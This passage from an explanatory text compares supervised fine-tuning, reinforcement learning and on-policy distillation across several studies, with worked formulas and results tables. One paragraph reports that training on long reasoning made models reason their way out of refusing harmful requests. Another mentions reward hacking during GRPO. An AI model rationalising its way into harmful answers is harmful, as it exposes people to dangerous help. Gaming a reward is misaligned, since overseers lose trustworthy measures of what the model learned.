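Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how much damage the mismatch can do. Suppose a task takes *T* steps, each wrong step costs 1, and the learner errs with probability *ε* in situations that the demonstrator also meets. In the worst case, one mistake leads to unfamiliar situations in which every later step is wrong too. A first mistake at step *t* then costs *T* − *t* + 1, so the expected cost is at most

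$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \;\leq\; \varepsilon T^2$$

With an error rate *ε* of 1% and *T* = 20 steps, the bound *εT*² is 4. Interactive correction addresses this by having an expert show the right action in situations the learner itself has reached. If the learner can then recover from each mistake at once, the bound falls to *εT*, or 0.2. Doubling the task length doubles this bound but quadruples *εT*².

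These are worst cases. A model that gets a color wrong early in a caption can usually still describe the rest of the picture, while a robot that knocks over a bowl may be unable to finish its task.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that imitation error need not grow with task length, even without interaction. Their result applies to the kind of loss that SFT uses. It requires that the total reward for a task doesn't grow with its length, as when a task simply succeeds or fails, and that the learner's complexity doesn't grow either, as when the same weights serve every step. The learner must also be able to represent the demonstrator's behavior. If the demonstrator acts unpredictably, the error falls more slowly as demonstrations are added.

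A rough calculation shows why this works. If a failed task counts as a loss of 1 however early it goes wrong, the expected loss is at most the chance of making any mistake, which is at most *εT*, where *ε* is the error rate per step. A demonstration of *T* steps also contains *T* training examples, so with *n* demonstrations *ε* can fall in proportion to 1/(*nT*). The *T*s cancel, leaving a bound on the expected loss proportional to 1/*n*. Long tasks therefore don't always require feedback on the learner's own actions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a given number of demonstrations is enough.

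### A robot trained by both methods

In *EmbodyAgent*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an open VLM with 9 billion parameters to control a simulated robot arm. At each turn, the model explains its plan and writes a short Python program. The program can request camera images and send movement commands to the arm, each consisting of seven numbers. The model then receives the program's output, including any error messages, and writes the next program.

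The team trained the model in three steps:

1. A stronger VLM attempted the tasks 1,620 times. The team kept 100 successful episodes, ten for each of ten tasks, which gave 1,475 example answers.
2. The 9B model went through these answers ten times with ordinary SFT, which updated its image encoder as well as its language model.
3. The model attempted the tasks itself, and RL made the actions from its more successful attempts more likely.

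The test used 100 starting positions not used in training, ten for each task. The untrained model succeeded from none of them, the SFT model from 14 and the RL model from 84. The RL model also needed fewer turns, with a median of 11 programs per episode compared with 36 for the SFT model.

The RL step used a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes eight attempts from the same starting position, and each attempt *i* earns a reward *R*<sub>i</sub>. Training then raises or lowers the probability of everything the model wrote in that attempt according to its advantage:

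$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s}$$

Here *R̄* is the group's average reward and *s* is its standard deviation. If one attempt gets a reward of 1 and the other seven get 0, the successful one has an advantage of 2.47 and each failure has −0.35. Dai and colleagues gave a clean success a reward of 1, deducted 0.05 for every program that raised an error, and never gave a failure more than 0.

If all eight attempts fail in the same way, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. With success probability *p*, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

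$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

A model that never succeeds produces no mixed groups, meaning groups with both successes and failures. After SFT, the model succeeded in 8.4% of its attempts early in RL training. If that rate had been the same for every starting position, about half the groups would have been mixed. SFT gave RL some successes to reinforce, even though 14 successes out of 100 would be a poor final result.

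Dai and colleagues attribute SFT's low score to the mismatch described by Ross and Bagnell, in which the student trains only on the teacher's programs and errors but encounters its own in use. That is plausible, but the two stages also used very different amounts of experience. SFT used 100 episodes, while 64 rounds of RL with up to 32 mixed groups each come to as many as 16,384 episodes. They ran no control with several thousand demonstrations, so it is unclear how well SFT could have done. The test also used the same ten tasks as the training, so the 84% score measures reliability from new starting positions, not the ability to do new tasks.

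Errors also compounded in RL. When a program failed, its error message became part of the context for the next turn, and the model could get stuck writing more faulty code. Dai and colleagues found that the overall success rate was slow to reflect this, so they tracked each type of failure separately. During training, they ended an episode after four programs with runtime errors, but they removed this limit for the test.

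### When the rules change after training

A model can also face unfamiliar situations when the task changes. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama-3.2-Vision-11B in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. The claim in the title was widely repeated, and much of the later research tested it.

One task is a card game in which the model receives four cards, as text or as a picture, and has to combine their numbers into a formula that equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the changed version they count as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt includes the new rule. The other task is navigation through street photographs, which also has a text-only version. The model trains with compass directions such as "north" and then has to use relative ones such as "left".

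Chu and colleagues gave the model some SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation. A program checked each answer during RL and returned a score and a message, after which the model could try again. Two further tests kept the rules and changed the pictures, from black suits to red ones and from New York to routes in nine cities around the world. All figures are percentages:

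| Test | Shared starting point | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as pictures, new values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation from text, new directions | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation from pictures, new directions | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Red cards as pictures | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation from pictures, other cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

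RL improved on the starting point in every test, and SFT made every score worse. But the sizes of the changes need some care, because the figures for new directions count correct steps rather than complete routes. With pictures, neither method completed more than 1% of those routes. If steps were independent, a model that gets 45% of them right would complete a ten-step route about once in 3,000 attempts. The test in other cities has only 18 routes, and its percentages correspond to 3 completed routes for the starting model, 2 after SFT and 14 after RL.

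SFT's drop to 2.5% may also come largely from one kind of mistake. The example routes that Chu and colleagues print begin with a turn, and an episode ends when the model runs out of attempts. A model that keeps writing "north" where the new rule requires "left" may never reach the forward steps, which work the same way under both rules.

RL also made the model better at reading the cards, while more SFT made it worse. Chu and colleagues suspect that SFT fit the many tokens of the formula at the expense of the few that name the cards. Similarly, the earlier caption had a low loss even though it named the wrong object. RL's better card recognition is less surprising, though, because its reward included a 1.5-point penalty for misreading the cards.

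SFT struggled with pictured cards even under the original rules. Across ten additional runs with different learning rates and different parts of the model frozen, its success rate never rose clearly above 30%. It therefore failed under the new rules partly because it hadn't learned the game in the first place. The text version of navigation is a clearer example of a model learning a skill but failing to apply it when the wording changes.

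Chu and colleagues found that RL depended on SFT. In the text-only card game, every RL run that started from the base model failed because the model wrote long, rambling responses, and the checking program couldn't extract an answer to reward. A first round of SFT fixed the output format, which demonstrations teach well. RL also failed after too much SFT. When it started from a navigation model that got fewer than 1% of steps right under the new directions, it couldn't restore the model's ability to follow them.

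### What better demonstrations changed

The SFT examples in these experiments all stated the same rule, and the card answers gave a formula without any reasoning. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) changed both in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. Their experiments are text-only and run on the same card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares.

They first tested what an ordinary SFT model had learned. After training with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of simple Sokoban puzzles. When the prompt replaced these commands with digits, its score fell to 0%. With the same new prompt, but with the scoring program set to accept the old words, the model scored 93%. It could still solve most of the puzzles, but it kept using the old words instead of the digits.

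This behavior follows from the loss. If an instruction never changes during training, a model can predict every answer without using it. Lin and colleagues therefore gave each training example its own names for the moves, and varied the values of the face cards. Separately, they replaced bare answers with worked reasoning. These are the success rates for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Sokoban, digits as commands | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, values of 11 to 13 | Five cards |
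|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on bare answers | 0% | 19% | 6% | 0% |
| With varied prompts | 89% | 9% | 7% | 1% |
| With worked reasoning | 80% | 28% | 86% | 26% |
| With both | 98% | 40% | 89% | 29% |
| RL after a short SFT stage | 69% | 10% | 80% | 22% |

SFT with both changes beat RL in all four tests. With a Llama model, RL still did better on the five-card game, 37% to 23%.

Lin and colleagues attribute most of SFT's apparent memorization to fixed prompts. The Sokoban results support this explanation, but the card game results fit it less well. On the values that Chu and colleagues had tested, varied prompts raised the score only from 6% to 7%, and nearly all the improvement came from worked reasoning. Numbers above 10 require new arithmetic as well as attention to the rule, and a model trained on bare formulas had no procedure for that arithmetic.

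Both sides of this comparison used RL. The worked reasoning for SFT came from Qwen3-8B models that the team had first trained with RL on each task, and the team kept only their correct solutions. SFT successfully copied the results of RL, but it needed RL to produce its training data. The team also chose each method's checkpoint by its average on the reported tests, which can somewhat inflate all the scores.

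Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the amount and source of the data in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, also with text-only models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve kinds of reasoning outside mathematics. RL raised the average on these from 33.8 to 43.8.

During RL, the model generates eight answers to every question, while a typical SFT dataset has one. Hou and colleagues closed this gap in steps:

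| SFT data | Examples | Reasoning outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer per question | About 15,000 | Well below RL |
| As many correct answers as RL had produced | About 39,000 | Slightly below RL |
| As many answers in total, right and wrong | About 138,000 | Comparable to RL |
| The same total, from two sources | About 138,000 | Better than RL |

SFT on correct answers alone fell slightly short of parity. To reach it, SFT also had to include about 98,000 answers with wrong results, more than two thirds of the dataset. Hou and colleagues suggest that these answers still contain useful intermediate steps. They also found that larger datasets covered more of the rarer ways to solve a problem.

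The best mixture took 90% of its answers from a model that had already gone through RL and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B. As in Lin and colleagues' work, SFT depended on an earlier RL run for its best data. The experiment shows that imitation can pass on what a model learned through RL, and even improve on it, but it doesn't show that a developer could have skipped RL.

Answer format may also explain some of the gap. In the comparison with one answer per question, the base model scored 9.2 on MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options, and the RL model scored 45.7. SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers lowered the base model's score to 1.1. Random guessing would score higher, so the SFT model was probably giving answers the scoring program couldn't parse.

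Training length also matters. Ren, Wang and colleagues (*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, 2026) trained text-only models on 20,480 mathematical solutions with long reasoning. After one pass, Qwen3-14B-Base had improved at mathematics but showed little or no gain elsewhere, as earlier studies had reported. Scores on several other tests then recovered, and after eight passes they were above their original level. Accuracy on difficult science questions rose from 44.1% to 63.3%, and on programming problems from 37.5% to 55.1%.

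For the same number of updates, repetition was more useful than new examples. Eight passes through 2,500 solutions gave 59.9% on the science questions, compared with 46.8% for one pass through all 20,000. By contrast, Gekhman and colleagues had found that long training on unfamiliar facts was harmful. The results may differ because a model needs repetition to learn a procedure, such as checking its own work, that it can apply to other problems, while a memorized fact doesn't transfer in this way.

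The recovery wasn't universal. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, imitated the length of the solutions but gained little or nothing from them. Training on short human-written solutions of uneven quality cut the 14B model's programming score from 37.5% to 20.4%. Training on long reasoning also made all three models tested for safety more willing to answer harmful requests, much more so than training on the same solutions without the reasoning. In many cases the model reasoned its way out of refusing, for example by concluding that its answer was for educational purposes.

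Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO, using the same questions and the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, and results on general skills were mixed. They do not conclude that SFT is better, because the two runs used different amounts of computation and GRPO is sensitive to its reward.

### SFT and RL on the same visual problems

Most of this evidence comes from text-only models. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, ran the comparison on four VLMs, using questions about diagrams, charts and other pictures from the same source for both methods. They also tested DAPO, a version of GRPO that discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. The figures are averages over four sets of mathematical problems with images:

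| Model | Before | SFT | GRPO | DAPO | SFT, then DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3 | 33.0 | 31.4 | 31.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5 | 49.6 | 47.8 | 49.7 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 56.0 | 55.9 |

SFT did better than RL on the weakest model and worse on the strongest. Yu and colleagues' explanation is that a model that rarely finds the right answer produces too few groups that mix right and wrong answers. For the same reason, SFT before RL helped the weaker models, as it did in EmbodyAgent. SFT first made no difference to DAPO on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which already solved many of the problems.

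SFT also needed fewer questions, since training on 2,000 examples gave about the same result as GRPO on 20,000. GRPO kept improving with more data, though, while SFT leveled off. SFT also had more information to learn from. Its training answers contained full solutions selected from the output of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B, while GRPO had only the final answers to check against. For the weaker models, SFT meant learning from a much better solver, which is an advantage of demonstrations when such a solver exists.

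RL can overfit too. In GRPO runs on 5,000 and 10,000 examples, the reward kept rising while accuracy on separate test problems leveled off and then fell. Yu and colleagues call this reward hacking, but 90% of the reward came from correct answers, so the model may simply have overfit the training questions. Doing SFT first reduced the problem.

These results are consistent with Song and colleagues' earlier comparison only if the outcome depends on the model and the data. In that comparison, both DPO and a small test of RL beat SFT on visual tasks. Yu and colleagues tested only Qwen models, mainly on mathematics. They didn't repeat the rule changes that had made SFT collapse in Chu and colleagues' experiments, and neither Lin nor Hou tested their remedies on images. So it is still unknown whether varied prompts and worked reasoning would keep SFT from collapsing on the task with photographed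 streets.

### A teacher that scores the student's own words

RL rewards a whole answer with one number, which gives little guidance about which word went wrong. On-policy distillation gives guidance at every word. The developers of Qwen3-VL used it after SFT to train their smaller models. It works as follows:

1. The student receives a prompt and writes its own answer.
2. The teacher receives the same prompt and the student's answer. At each position it calculates how probable every possible next token would be, given the words the student has written so far.
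3. Training moves the student's probabilities at each position towards the teacher's.
4. The student writes new answers with its updated weights, and the process repeats.

If *y* is the student's answer and *p*<sub>T</sub> is the teacher, a simple form of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big), \qquad y \sim p_\theta$$

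In the form above, the gradient on each logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's. SFT is the special case in which the teacher gives the demonstrated token a probability of one. Some developers swap the two distributions, which puts more weight on tokens the student favors and the teacher doesn't.

Suppose a problem says that a box holds two red and three blue marbles and asks for the total. After "There are", the student gives "four" a probability of 0.60, "five" 0.30 and "six" 0.10. The teacher gives them 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. Subtracting the teacher's probabilities from the student's gives gradients of +0.55, −0.60 and +0.05, so the update lowers the probability of "four" and raises that of "five". If the student has already written "four", the teacher also scores the words that follow. It may give a high probability to a correction such as "no, five", so the student can learn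 to recover from its own mistake.

When a teacher model gives feedback on a student model's own answers, the training is close to the interactive correction in Ross and Bagnell's analysis, where an expert advises the learner in situations the learner has reached. This removes the mismatch between training and use to the extent that the teacher gives good advice in those situations. The teacher also provides thousands of probabilities per position, while RL provides one reward per answer, and it can help a student that never succeeds.

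The other limits of imitation remain, because the student is still trained to match the teacher. If the teacher misreads a chart, its scores for the student's words reflect that mistake. Qwen3-VL's distillation used only text, so it couldn't correct mistakes about images, and its gains in visual reasoning presumably came from better reasoning in text.

On-policy distillation also requires access to the teacher's token probabilities. Dai and colleagues couldn't have used it for their robot because their teacher was a commercial model that returned only text. It is simplest when the teacher and student use the same list of tokens, as models in one family usually do.

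A teacher model's feedback on a flawed answer can also be unreliable. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) examined a version in which one text-only model is both teacher and student. The teacher has the correct answer in its prompt, while the student has only the question. Early in training, the student's answers are often wrong. The teacher then has to predict the next word of a wrong answer while its prompt contains the correct one, which Zhu and colleagues argue can produce a noisy training signal.

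An alternative, gold-conditioned distillation, has the teacher and student both follow the dataset's correct answer instead of the student's own. The student still learns from the teacher's full probabilities, so it doesn't treat every wording other than the demonstration's as equally wrong. But it no longer practices on its own mistakes, which brings back the original mismatch between training and use.

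### What the model forgets

Zhu and colleagues measured both learning and forgetting in four models that they trained to write correct calls to software tools. The first number in each cell is accuracy on the new task, and the second is the average over five general tests:

| Model | Before | SFT | On-policy self-distillation | Gold-conditioned distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 34.0, 64.4 | 60.8, 59.7 | 55.7, 61.7 | 66.3, 59.7 |
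| Qwen3-4B-Base | 36.1, 62.0 | 62.9, 57.0 | 60.8, 60.4 | 71.1, 57.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.6, 66.0 | 66.0, 64.0 | 35.1, 66.0 | 67.0, 64.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 55.7, 63.6 | 62.9, 60.8 | 63.9, 59.1 | 65.0, 61.2 |

Training on the student's own answers preserved general skills best in three of the four models, but it usually taught less of the new task. The Llama model kept all its general skills but got worse at the new task. A low rate of forgetting is worth little if the model hasn't learned anything, so readers need to consider forgetting and new-task performance together.

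Several text-only studies report that RL forgets less than SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues, whose work Lin and colleagues summarize, found that forgetting grows with the distance between the trained model's answers and the original's, and that RL tends to stay closer. A short calculation shows why it might. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the original model, *C* the set of correct answers and *q* a demonstrator who gives only correct ones. Then

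$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_0) = -\log p_0(C) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,p_0(\cdot \mid C)\big)$$

The first term is the minimum distance a model must move to always answer correctly. The second term measures how much the demonstrator's correct answers differ from the model's own. Idealized RL with a pass/fail reward removes the wrong answers and keeps the right ones in the same proportions, so its second term is zero.

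In the marble example, suppose the original model answers "Five" 30% of the time, "There are five" 10% of the time and "Four" 60% of the time. Idealized RL produces a model that answers "Five" 75% of the time and "There are five" 25% of the time, at a distance of −log 0.4 = 0.92 from the original model. SFT on demonstrations that always read "There are five" produces a model at a distance of −log 0.1 = 2.30. Both models always answer correctly, but SFT has also changed the wording by updating weights that other tasks share.

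The same formula implies that a model should forget less during SFT when the demonstrations resemble its own correct answers. Yu and colleagues found that training VLMs on demonstrations from the same Qwen family caused little loss on three general visual tests, while demonstrations from more varied sources caused clearly larger drops. Hou and colleagues' preference for data from an RL-tuned version of the same model is consistent with this.

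In practice, RL doesn't always keep a model close to its starting point, and neither EmbodyAgent's training nor DAPO includes a penalty for moving away from it. When Yu and colleagues trained their strongest VLM on visual mathematics, its average score on five general visual tests fell from 69.3 to 67.4 with SFT, 67.1 with GRPO and 65.8 with DAPO. The losses were on different tests. On RealWorldQA, which covers everyday scenes, SFT lowered the score from 68.8 to 64.4, while GRPO raised it to 70.1. On the hard version of MM-Vet, which has open-ended questions, the score started at 56.1 and barely changed with SFT, but fell to 48.9 with GRPO and 44.3 with DAPO.
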